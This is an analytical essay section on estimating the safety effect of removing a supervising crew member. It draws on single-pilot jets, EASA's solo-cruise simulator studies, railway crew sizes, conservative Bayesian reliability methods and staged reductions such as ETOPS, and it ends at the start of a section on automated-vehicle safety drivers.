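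In its notice, the FAA lists accidents among its reasons for ending the practice but gives at least as much weight to broken rules. In 2024 the agency began reviewing the training providers that held the exemptions. Besides the poor records and falsified checks mentioned earlier, it found flight training in devices that the exemptions' conditions did not allow. Of 14 holders in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get an extension because they had broken the conditions or had not answered the FAA's questions.

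The FAA also objected to the exemptions because training providers held them but had no further contact with the pilots they had approved. A pilot could therefore keep flying alone without knowing that the exemption had ended.

In the FAA's comparison, Citations flown under the exemption had about twice the accident rate of other single-pilot Citations. That rate is per aircraft, not per flight hour, according to a footnote in the notice. If each exempted jet flew 300 hours a year and each of the others flew 150, the hourly rates would be about equal. If those hours were reversed, the exempted jets would have about four times the hourly rate of the others.

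The notice also cites two fatal accidents in 2025. In one, the pilot had received an improper check six months earlier, and in the other, the aircraft had no qualified second pilot aboard. Investigators had not determined the cause of either accident.

This evidence may justify ending the exemption, since an operator that wants one must show an equivalent level of safety, and poorly trained pilots are a good reason to doubt it. But both groups in the accident comparison had a single pilot, and the notice contains no comparison with two-pilot operations. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, seems to have overlooked this. According to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), he told an industry meeting in October that single-pilot Citations under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations.

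AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports that two groups representing pilots and operators asked for a 90-day pause. They complained that the FAA had not released its accident data and was treating compliant operators the same as noncompliant ones. Bedford said he was open to further talks, including about extra training and modified aircraft.

To measure the second pilot's effect, the FAA would need accident rates per flight hour for similarly trained pilots flying the same Citation models alone and with a second pilot. The exemption allowed both kinds of flight for 40 years, but the FAA still had to make assumptions about how many pilots were aboard in the accidents it counted.

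## Estimating what the removed person was preventing

No airline has one pilot fly a large jet alone for hours while the other sleeps, so nobody can compare accident rates with and without the second pilot. An assessor has to estimate the difference from flights with both pilots on duty. But a record made under supervision reflects both the operation and its supervisor, and their effects can be hard to separate.

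### Separating the operation from its supervisor

The hazard rate, h, is how often situations arise that would end in an accident if the supervisor did nothing. The catch fraction, c, is the share of those situations that the supervisor resolves in time. The accident rate is therefore h(1 − c) with the supervisor and h without one.

Suppose an airline has flown n hours without an accident. By the rule of three, h(1 − c) is at most 3/n. Dividing by 1 − c gives an upper bound of 3/(n(1 − c)) on the accident rate without the supervisor. The table shows this bound for a million hours without an accident, assuming that nothing else catches the hazards.

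| Catch fraction | Upper bound with the supervisor (accidents per million hours) | Upper bound without the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 90% | 3 | 30 |
| 99% | 3 | 300 |

The 300 in the last row is an upper bound, not a forecast. The true rate without the supervisor could be anywhere from zero to 300 accidents per million hours. More accident-free hours with the supervisor aboard would lower the upper bounds for both the supervised and unsupervised rates, but the unsupervised bound would still be 100 times the supervised one.

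Opponents of a cut can abuse this model by claiming, without evidence, that the person in the post catches 99% of hazards. They could claim the same about a third or fourth pilot. Anyone who relies on a high c therefore needs evidence for it, just as proponents of the cut need evidence for a low h.

Proponents may well be right that c is low. If a supervisor catches only 10% of hazards, removing that person raises the accident rate by about 11%. The absolute increase is hc, the rate at which the supervisor was preventing accidents, and it can be tiny even when c is high. For example, if hazards arise once in a billion hours, a supervisor who catches every hazard prevents only one accident in that time.

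The number of accidents a person prevents also depends on the other safeguards in place. Suppose engineers on a railway make 100 errors a year that would each cause a collision if nobody caught them, and conductors catch 80. There are 20 collisions a year with conductors and would be 100 without. The railway then fits automatic brakes that stop 99% of these trains, whether or not the conductor has noticed the error. Now there are 0.2 collisions a year with conductors and would be one without. Removing the conductors still multiplies collisions by five, but it adds 0.8 a year instead of 80. If the brakes fail only on rails so slippery that a conductor couldn't stop the train either, removing the conductors adds no collisions.

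New equipment that replaces the supervisor has to catch at least as large a share of the hazards. If the supervisor caught 99% and the equipment catches 95%, there will be five times as many accidents. The change can also affect h. A lone pilot has nobody to chat with, which removes one source of distraction but may make it harder to stay awake.

### How quiet hours lower attention

A supervisor tends to catch a smaller share of problems when little happens. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double-length jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only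 1% did.

Supervisors in a very safe operation may therefore be rather poor at their job, because they almost never see the problems they are looking for. This strengthens the case for cutting the second person, who may contribute less than the job description suggests. But it also makes relying on the remaining person riskier, because they will be watching the same instruments, which rarely show a problem.

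Two people can lose attention at the same time. In October 2009, both pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 were absorbed in their laptops and flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis before a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival. If each pilot normally misses 10% of altitude errors, independently of the other, the second catches 90% of the errors the first misses. If both are so tired on a night flight that each misses half, the second catches only 50% of the errors the first misses.

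### Measuring how often supervisors step in

The most direct evidence is a log of each time the supervisor intervened to correct something, but few such logs exist. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wrote in its 2021 position paper *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that there are many statistics on failures but almost no data on when pilots "save the day".

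Suppose an airline asks its crews to log every correction by the second pilot, and they log 4,000 in two million cruise hours. Most of the errors would have caused no accident even without the second pilot, because the first pilot would have noticed a minute later or an alarm would have sounded. If reviewers judge that one in 10,000 would have ended in an accident, the second pilots prevented 0.4 accidents, or one per five million hours. This estimates hc, the number of accidents that removing them would add. But the reviewers are guessing about events that never happened. If their guess is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from one accident per 500,000 hours to one per 50 million.

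Crews will also fail to log some corrections. If they log 20%, the estimate has to be multiplied by five. The log also doesn't include any care the first pilot takes because a colleague is watching.

Proponents of a cut can use logs too. If a reliable log showed no interventions of any kind in ten million hours, the upper bound on hc would be 0.3 accidents per million hours. That would be much better evidence for a cut than ten million hours without an accident, and operators could collect it without removing anyone from the cockpit.

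Airlines also send trained observers on normal flights to note what goes wrong and how the crew responds. Using such observations, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry reported in 2013 that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, applied that share to about 244 million airline departures over ten years, which gives 49 million flights with a malfunction. They assumed that human error contributed to 80% of the 388 accidents in the same period, or about 310. Pilots therefore managed a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident that involved human error.

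This figure is a useful corrective to accident statistics, which count pilots' errors but not their successes. But many malfunctions are minor, so pilots prevented fewer than 49 million accidents. The figure also counts flights handled by a whole crew, and one pilot might have managed most of them alone.

NASA and the FAA tested the second pilot's contribution more directly in a simulator. Bailey and colleagues reported in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (2017) that when systems failed, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than crews of two, and rated safety and their own performance as worse. However, pilots overcame the failures in every crew arrangement, so the second pilot seems to have added a margin of safety without being needed to overcome those particular failures.

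Researchers can also measure c in a simulator by planting errors. Suppose a scripted first pilot makes 100 dangerous mistakes and the second pilots catch 90. The estimate of c is then 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%. Removing the second pilot would multiply accidents from these mistakes by ten, with a range of about six to 20. Pilots expect trouble in a simulator, so their c is probably higher there than on a quiet night flight.

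Task analysis, as described in the first section, is worth doing first because it shows which kinds of hazard the logs and simulators need to cover, but it does not provide h or c.

### The European study of solo cruise

In a study completed for EASA in June 2025, Rutten and colleagues used task analysis and simulation to examine whether one pilot could fly the cruise, while the other slept, as safely as two pilots do now. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then went through about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and asked what would change with one pilot at the controls.

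In many of these situations, nobody would check the lone pilot's decisions, and the sleeping pilot could not take over straight after waking. The manufacturers said new systems would help but had not given details, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

#### Emergencies in an A350 simulator

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine two-pilot crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot flew alone until something went wrong.

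On a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover, and then needed a hospital urgently. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. On a flight from Munich to San Francisco, one hydraulic system failed, then a second failed just as the captain returned.

The captains waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping, and came back a few minutes after the call. To imitate sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, they were supposed to take no action until 15 minutes after the call.

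The researchers filmed the flights and asked the pilots to rate their workload and how well they understood the situation. While alone, the pilots gave mental demand a median rating of 3.0 out of 10 in the medical emergency and 7.9 in the hydraulic failure. Individual ratings for the hydraulic failure ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme. All nine switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot, which he blamed on his workload, and noticed only because an alarm sounded.

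These ratings probably understate the load on a pilot who is really alone, because in 11 of the 18 flights the captain broke the 15-minute rule. The pilots said the A350's automation made the hydraulic failure much easier to handle than it would have been in older Airbus models.

In eight flights the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of these the crew later changed it. Only one of the four original choices was a clear mistake, so the changes do not amount to four errors that a second pilot caught. The pilot who made that mistake had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it was closed, and realised this while explaining the situation to the captain. But his captain had also asked for directions to Lisbon, and another crew's captain had initially chosen it too.

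Two of the other changes sent the aircraft to London, about an hour farther away. Those crews had left the thrust reversers, which still worked, out of their landing calculations. The researchers were unsure whether a longer flight with two failed hydraulic systems was safer. In these cases the second pilot may not have improved the decision.

The experiment also showed that a lone pilot may hesitate to wake a sleeping supervisor, who can catch only what the pilot reports. In the medical emergency, four pilots called the captain early, while five waited until the doctor demanded an immediate landing. Almost all participants mentioned social pressure not to wake a colleague, especially a captain, without good reason. Some said they would have waited even longer on a real flight.

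No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout, so the results cannot show how much worse the lone pilots did. Niedermeier and Buch say they aimed to find possible hazards, not to measure how often those hazards would occur.

#### Sleep and fatigue in an A320 simulator

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the other experiment, in which the resting pilots really slept. The researchers wanted ten crews but could recruit only five in ten months. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep, and the simulated flight began at six.

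Two captains flew alone for the full two and a half hours. For the other three crews, the researchers announced an airport closure after 67 minutes so that the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, they started an engine fire.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone. Several thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and one thought a tired lone pilot might be a bigger problem in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up. But the captains were short of sleep and could not have coffee or food, and no crew flew the same route with two pilots awake. The fatigue may therefore have come from the early start as much as from being alone.

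The fire results were better for the proposal than one might expect. Crews with a newly woken pilot took 1.0 minutes on average to press the fire button, and crews whose resting pilot had been awake for an hour took 0.9 minutes. However, one of the three newly woken pilots felt unfit to help, and his captain did both jobs. Sleep recordings worked for two of the three, and both of those pilots had woken from light sleep. Pilots who wake from deep sleep would probably do worse, and earlier research found that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

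#### Incapacitation

The second pilot's value is easiest to quantify when the first pilot is incapacitated. ECA cites the aviation-medicine "1% rule", under which a second pilot cuts the risk of a fatal accident from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. The rule accepts a 1% chance per year that a pilot will become incapacitated, or about one in a million per hour. It assumes that a second pilot always takes over successfully in cruise but fails about one time in 100 during the tenth of the flight nearest the ground. This gives a catch fraction of 99.9% and one fatal accident from incapacitation per billion hours.

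The 51 safe landings in the American accident data in the previous section are consistent with this figure but cannot confirm it, because they show only that c is above about 94%, with 95% confidence.

In solo cruise, if the pilot at the controls collapses, someone or something must notice and wake the sleeping pilot. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulation in which fellow crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. They want a detection system to perform similarly, but found no single instrument that can detect every kind of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but this is slow, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

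Equal safety may not require matching the 90 seconds. If a pilot faints in steady cruise, the autopilot can keep the aircraft stable for several minutes without harm. A confused pilot who enters wrong commands is more dangerous, and a colleague would be much better than a sensor at noticing the confusion.

Rutten and colleagues warn that if the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask. They also point out that healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, but the solo periods would last up to 150 minutes and the lone pilot could not leave the seat.

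### "Not demonstrated" and "shown unsafe"

EASA concluded that, within the limits of the research, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that solo cruise is as safe as the current cockpit. This doesn't establish that solo cruise is less safe. Fourteen crews in simulators could not have demonstrated equal safety even if it were perfectly safe, and the researchers did not calculate an accident rate for solo cruise.

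But the study also identified specific things that the second pilot does, such as checking decisions and noticing a colleague's confusion, and found no adequate replacement for them. Solo cruise in today's cockpit is therefore probably less safe than flying with two pilots, though nobody knows by how much. Better rest could offset some of the loss, but the evidence for this is thin. Only two pilots in the A320 experiment completed the full rest period, and only one of them was clearly less tired than his captain afterwards.

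Reports of the finding can easily broaden it. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* presents it as a comparison between "one-pilot crew operations" and two-pilot crews, but the sentence on EASA's page concerns only solo cruise.

The finding does not refute the manufacturers' whole case, because they never proposed to use today's cockpit. They argue that advanced systems, new procedures and training together can make solo cruise safe. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the groups the project consulted, along with pilots' and airlines' associations. But a manufacturer that wants credit for a new system has to let someone test it, and the researchers did not have enough detail to test these systems.

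Pilots had set out their objections well before the study ended. In its 2021 paper, ECA opposed solo flying in any phase of an airline flight and said that the industry wanted longer duty hours at no cost. It also asked why manufacturers did not put the new technology into two-pilot cockpits if it was ready. The question is a good one, although pilots have jobs to protect. EASA now plans a similar approach, and wants proof that new cockpit technology helps on normal two-pilot flights before anyone considers a smaller crew. If a detection system runs while both pilots are awake, the airline can compare what the system detects with what the second pilot notices.

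### What Lac-Mégantic and Casselton can prove

Both sides in the American train crew dispute argued about two accidents from 2013. At Lac-Mégantic, the lone engineer parked his oil train for the night on a slope above the town. He set seven hand brakes and left a locomotive running to keep the air brakes charged. The locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, and the brakes slowly lost air pressure. The train rolled about seven miles, derailed in the town centre and exploded, killing 47 people.

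Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes. It listed 18 causes and contributing factors, including weak safety management at the railway, but could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. A conductor might have set more brakes or objected to leaving a faulty locomotive running, but one with the same training and employer might also have thought seven brakes were enough.

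The accident proves that this hazard exists and can kill dozens of people, but it is much weaker evidence about c. Suppose one-person trains ran 1% of all train miles, and we thought it equally likely that they were as safe as other trains or twice as dangerous. The chance that the worst accident of the period would involve one of them is 1% if they are equally safe and about 2% if they are twice as dangerous. Learning that it did involve one should therefore raise our belief in the doubled risk from 50% to about 66%. The increase should be smaller if railways with one-person crews also tend to have poor maintenance or training.

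At Casselton, a grain train derailed, and an oil train ran into one of its cars and caught fire. Nobody died. According to the FRA's 2016 proposal, crew members at the scene limited the fire's spread by moving undamaged tank cars away from it. This is hard for one person, because someone has to uncouple the cars on the ground while someone else drives the locomotive.

The larger crew did not prevent the Casselton accident, so h(1 − c) does not include any benefit from it. An assessor should therefore estimate how much harm each accident does, as well as the number of accidents. If a second person prevented no accidents but reduced the average damage by 20%, removing that person would raise the total damage by 25%. Casselton shows that a larger crew can reduce the damage from an accident, but one fire is not enough to estimate the average reduction.

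An assessor can still use a single accident to decide what to measure. After Lac-Mégantic, for example, a regulator could inspect several hundred parked trains without warning and compare how many hand brakes one-person and two-person crews had set. If one-person crews left 10% of trains with too few brakes set and two-person crews left 2%, that difference would be far better evidence of the second person's effect than the disaster was.

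## Adding other evidence and reducing supervision in stages

In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide whether to trust the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was no more than one failure per 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts looked at the tests, an analysis of the code and the quality of the programming, and could not agree that this evidence showed the software met the requirement. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure per 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, and later tests supported the new figure with high confidence.

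*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) points out that nobody could say clearly how confident the regulators had been before those tests, or what they had done about their remaining doubt.

Someone judging a staffing proposal often has the same mixture of evidence. Besides the operating record, there may be evidence about the design, such as how simple a new braking device is and how thoroughly engineers tested it. Bayesian inference can combine the two. The assessor starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing the record, and uses the record to update it. But a complete prior needs a probability for every possible accident rate, and hardly anyone can justify all of them. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence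 supports, then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

### An assessor who is 90% sure

Suppose a railway wants an automatic brake to take over from the conductor on a simple shuttle line. Based on the design and tests, an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of an accident on each trip is practically zero. If that is wrong, the assessor has no idea what the chance is. After n trips without an accident, the worst-case chance of an accident on the next trip is about 0.04/n.

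1. Treat "practically zero" as zero, and call the unknown chance in the other 10% of cases q.
2. If the chance is zero, n clean trips are certain. If it is q, the probability of n clean trips is (1 − q)ⁿ.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the clean trips reduce the belief in q from 0.1 to 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ). Multiplying this by q gives the chance of an accident on the next trip.
4. Find the q that makes the result as large as possible. Unless n is very small, this is about 1/n.

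After 1,000 clean trips, the worst q is about one in 1,000. At that rate the railway would have had a 37% chance of a clean record, so the belief in q falls from 10% to 0.037 / 0.937, or 3.9%. The chance of an accident on the next trip is then 3.9% of one in 1,000, or about one in 25,000.

This agrees with the results Bishop and colleagues tabulate for a 90% belief: 10% before any use, 2.6% after one clean use, 0.37% after ten, 0.039% after 100 and 0.0039% after 1,000. They also prove that spreading the doubt over several values of q cannot give a worse answer than putting it all on the worst value.

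Assuming a higher q would make an accident-free record more reassuring. If the assessor assumed that a faulty brake would cause an accident on every trip, a single trip without an accident would prove that the brake had no fault. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a prior that looks pessimistic before operation can produce optimistic conclusions afterwards.

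If "practically zero" means up to one in ten million, the formula also can't give a worst-case chance below one in ten million, however many clean trips the railway runs.

### Why 0.04/n is so much lower than 3/n

After 1,000 accident-free trips, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three accidents per 1,000 trips, about 76 times the figure just calculated. The two figures don't conflict, because they measure different things.

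The upper bound uses only the record, while the 0.04/n figure also uses the 90% belief. The 0.04/n figure is an average over the accident rates the assessor thinks possible. After 1,000 trips, the assessor sees a 96% chance of no danger and a 4% chance that the rate is one accident per 1,000 trips. A regulator who wants to know what the record proves by itself needs the bound. The average is more useful to someone who already has good evidence about the design and must decide about tomorrow's trip.

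Repeating the four steps for 10,000 more trips gives a worst-case chance of an accident of about 7%. The worst q is now nearer one in 4,000, because the most pessimistic prior depends on how many future trips are being considered. Multiplying the average by 10,000 would wrongly give 39%. All the trips share the same unknown accident probability, and the assessor is at least 90% sure that it is zero, so the chance of an accident can't exceed 10%.

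The low average depends heavily on the prior belief, as the same 1,000 clean trips show.

| Prior belief that the accident probability is practically zero | Worst-case chance of an accident on the next trip |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 270,000 |

### Overconfident priors

So the method improves greatly on a clean record alone, but only if the prior is sound. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Safety experts see few systems, and for the most reliable ones they never learn the true failure rate.

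Careful engineers have been badly wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) mentions that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, the same three researchers calculate how such mistakes affect risk. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a new aircraft has a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight, and we are 99% sure the claim is right. If it is wrong, the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. The worst-case chance on the next flight is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000, 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so halving the doubt would halve the worst-case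 risk, while improving the claim to one in ten billion would make almost no difference.

Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposes experiments to test whether confidence based on software standards leads to cautious predictions of failure-free operation. Without such tests, an assessor should at least repeat the calculation with a much weaker prior and see whether the decision changes.

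In a staffing case, the method suits equipment that replaces a supervisor better than it suits the people who remain. Engineers can analyse and test a device that brakes when it detects an obstacle, so it may be reasonable to be 90% confident that it has no dangerous design fault. They have no comparable way to verify that a tired pilot alone at night will make no dangerous mistake.

### Failures, dependent trials and changed conditions

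A single accident overturns the worked example, because it rules out the assessor's 90% belief that the accident probability is zero. The assessor has said nothing about how high the probability might be if it isn't zero, so in the worst case an accident is now nearly certain on every trip.

To avoid this, the assessor needs beliefs about more than one range of failure probabilities. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst case for any number of ranges, with or without failures in the record. In one example, an assessor wants to be about 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely, the assessor needs a record of 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who uses only what that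 prior implies about three ranges, and assumes the worst within each, needs 46,861. If the record includes one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

They also found that, with some priors, no amount of clean operation after a failure is enough. Suppose the assessor's only favourable belief is that the failure probability may be between one in a million and one in 1,000. After a failure and a very long clean run, the worst case within that range is one in 1,000. At that rate the software would handle 46 demands without failure only about 95.5% of the time, so the assessor can never reach 99%. Whoever sets up a trial should check for this first, because otherwise one failure may make the rest of the trial pointless.

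The calculations so far also assume that the trips are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an assessor who doubts this. At first, successful tests increase the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is acceptably low. But as the clean record grows, confidence can start to fall, because a very long run without recorded failures may mean that the tests were too easy or that nobody noticed the failures.

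If the assessor thinks the system may have no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. For an assessor who starts out 70% confident that there are no faults and 10% confident that each test tends to repeat the result of the last, the formula limits confidence to about 87.5%, however long the record. To go beyond that limit, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as harder tests or an audit of how incidents were recorded.

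Like the rule of three, this method is less reliable when conditions change, though evidence from earlier software versions can sometimes count, as discussed in the section on automated vehicles.

### Confidence bootstrapping

An operator can ask for permission to run a smaller crew for a limited period, then use the record from that period to support a request for the next, without having to prove at the start that the smaller crew will always be safe. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how long each new period can be. They give these figures for 95% confidence of no accident in the next period.

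| Prior belief that the accident probability is practically zero | Length of the next period, as a multiple of past accident-free operation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 93% | 10 |

Two clean months support another ten if the starting belief is 92%, but ten clean months support only two more if it is 50%. The last rows are less useful than they look because few people could say whether their confidence was 90% or 93%, yet that difference more than triples the permitted period, and anyone who started at 95% would not need a record at all.

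The multiples refer to the amount of operation, not calendar time. An operator that adds vehicles at a constant rate uses up the permitted operation sooner. With a 92% belief, one clean year then supports only another 1.45 years. In one of the paper's examples, two years of running five automated vehicles in a restricted place such as a mine supports another ten years with the same five vehicles. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the supported period drops to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the supported period never falls below about 15 months.

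The paper's method applies only if the system and its use stay the same, past trips are representative of future ones, and there have been no accidents. After even one accident, it gives no confidence in future operation. It therefore suits simple systems in controlled places, where people expect no accidents over the system's whole life, or the first months of operating a more complex system. On a large railway some accidents will happen with any crew, so the assessor would have to count only those that a second person would have prevented.

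### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

Aviation regulators have relaxed one safeguard in stages. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. Jet engines proved much more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s. In 1985 the FAA began to let approved airlines fly these planes up to 120 minutes from an airport, which made most North Atlantic routes possible, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180 minutes.

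The main measure was how often engines shut down in flight. The table shows the highest rates that current American certification rules normally allow. It also gives a rough estimate of the chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight if they fail independently and a diversion takes the full time allowed.

| Maximum diversion time | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines |
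|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million flights |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million flights |
| More than 180 minutes (here 240) | 0.01 | 1 in 156 million flights |

For the 180-minute limit, two engines running for eight hours at the maximum shutdown rate would have a shutdown on about one flight in 3,100. The chance that the other engine then fails within three hours is about one in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives a one in 52 million chance of losing both engines this way on a flight. At each stage, the stricter threshold lowers this chance by more than the longer diversion raises it.

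This was practical because shutdowns are frequent enough to count and hard to miss. An aircraft that qualifies on its service record normally needs 250,000 engine hours across the world's airlines, or about 15,600 eight-hour flights. Proving the one in 52 million figure directly, by the rule of three, would take about 156 million flights without a double failure. Still, 250,000 hours is a small sample. At the 180-minute threshold, it would contain about five shutdowns, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.04 per 1,000 hours, twice the threshold. The regulators accepted a measured rate rather than an upper bound, and also examined the causes of the shutdowns.

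Design evidence could replace some of the service record. The FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes in 1995, after extensive analysis and testing but before its first passenger flight. The FAA has also reversed a step. In 2018, after cracks appeared in the compressor blades of some Rolls-Royce engines, it cut the limit for the Boeing 787s that used them from 330 minutes to 140. It was concerned that if one engine failed, the other would have to run harder for hours and might fail for the same reason.

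The shutdown rate doesn't cover every danger. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people aboard leaked fuel over the Atlantic until both engines stopped. The pilots glided it to the Azores and everyone survived.

Reducing a crew is harder to justify this way. The engine shutdown rate measured under the old rule was a fair guide to the rate under the new one, because flying near an airport does not make engines more reliable. But a crew's error rate depends on the second person, who corrects some errors before anyone records them. We also know how two shutdowns lead to an accident, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many wrong altitude settings lead to an accident.

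### A procedure for removing a crew member

The precedent and the calculations suggest a procedure. Suppose a railway wants to run trains with one crew member, and event recorders on its two-person trains on similar lines automatically log four lapses, such as speeding or late braking, per 10,000 train miles.

1. Begin where an accident would do the least harm. The railway could choose a slow freight line with few road crossings and no hazardous cargo. Before removing anyone, it can keep the conductor aboard but tell them to step in only when necessary, and log each time they do. EASA's plan to try new cockpit technology with two pilots first follows the same idea.
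2. Keep a way to restore supervision. The conductors should stay employed and qualified during the trial, with one in a road vehicle near the line. If the railway dismisses them on the first day, it can't quickly reverse the change.
3. Fix the exposure and the pass mark in advance. The railway might plan 25,000 one-person train miles a month for ten months. At the two-person rate, we would expect 100 lapses.
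4. Measure frequent precursors, meaning lesser events that share a cause with the feared accident. The trial will probably have no serious accident whether or not one-person trains are safe, so the lapses provide most of the evidence. For emergencies too rare to appear at all, such as the engineer collapsing, the railway needs staged tests.
5. Audit the recording for both crew sizes. If the recorders work on 95% of two-person trips but only 70% of one-person trips, the lapse counts are not comparable.
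6. Name the events that reverse the step, and give the decision to someone whose budget does not benefit from the smaller crew. The conductors might return after any accident that a second person could have prevented, after 19 lapses in one month, or after an audit that finds missing data.

The pass mark could be 106 lapses or fewer. One-person trains would then have about a 5% chance of passing if their lapse rate was 25% higher than before, and about a 75% chance if the rate was unchanged. If the railway could repeat a failed trial once, the chance that the worse operation eventually passed would rise to about 9%, so the parties should agree on any second attempt beforehand.

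They should also know how likely the reversal rule is to be triggered by mistake. If lapses stay at an average of ten a month, there is about a 7% chance that some month in the trial reaches 19. If the true rate doubles, each month has about a 62% chance of reaching 19, so the railway would probably detect the increase within two months.

Passing one stage supports moving to a somewhat larger or harder one, but not running one-person trains everywhere. If the assessor was 82% sure beforehand that a second person prevents practically no accidents on this line, bootstrapping would allow another 250,000 miles there. Busier lines need their own comparison, because the slow line may have none of the situations in which a conductor matters. A regulator could make these steps conditions of its permission, such as the special approval that large American railroads need for one-person trains.

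### The objection that this experiments on the public

An operator that reduces crew or supervision in stages is testing a possibly more dangerous operation on people who never agreed to take part. Unlike patients in a medical trial, who normally give consent, people who live beside a railway can't opt out. The operator expects to save on wages, so the people who bear any extra risk may get little of the benefit.

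Defenders can reply that any change to a dangerous operation has uncertain effects, and that making the change in stages limits the harm if it turns out badly. At the national rate of 1.34 human-factor accidents per million train miles, two-person crews would have about 0.34 accidents in a 250,000-mile trial. If one-person crews had twice that rate, the trial would cause about one-third of an extra accident on average. Making the same change at once across 100 million train miles a year would cause 134 extra accidents in the first year. Bishop and colleagues call gradual deployment "the only sure way" to build evidence that a new system is safe enough.

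This is a good argument against cutting every crew at once, but a weaker one against keeping the crews as they are. Someone who thinks the present crew is affordable can reasonably refuse even an expected one-third of an accident. To justify the trial, its supporters must show that a smaller crew would bring a worthwhile benefit, and that they can't settle the matter with intervention logs and simulators, which don't expose the public to added risk. They should also publish the pass mark and the results, including those of failed trials.

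A very small trial may be harder to defend than a larger one. In 10,000 train miles, the railway would expect four lapses if one-person crews were as good as two-person crews and five if they were 25% worse. It could not tell these two cases apart, so it would expose the public to some risk while learning almost nothing.

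## Removing the safety driver from automated vehicles

Waymo, the automated taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is one of the few operators to have removed a supervisor and then published enough data for outsiders to judge the result. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But when Waymo and its rivals first decided to remove the safety driver, nearly all their experience came from cars with a person ready to take over.

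### What the safety driver and remote staff do

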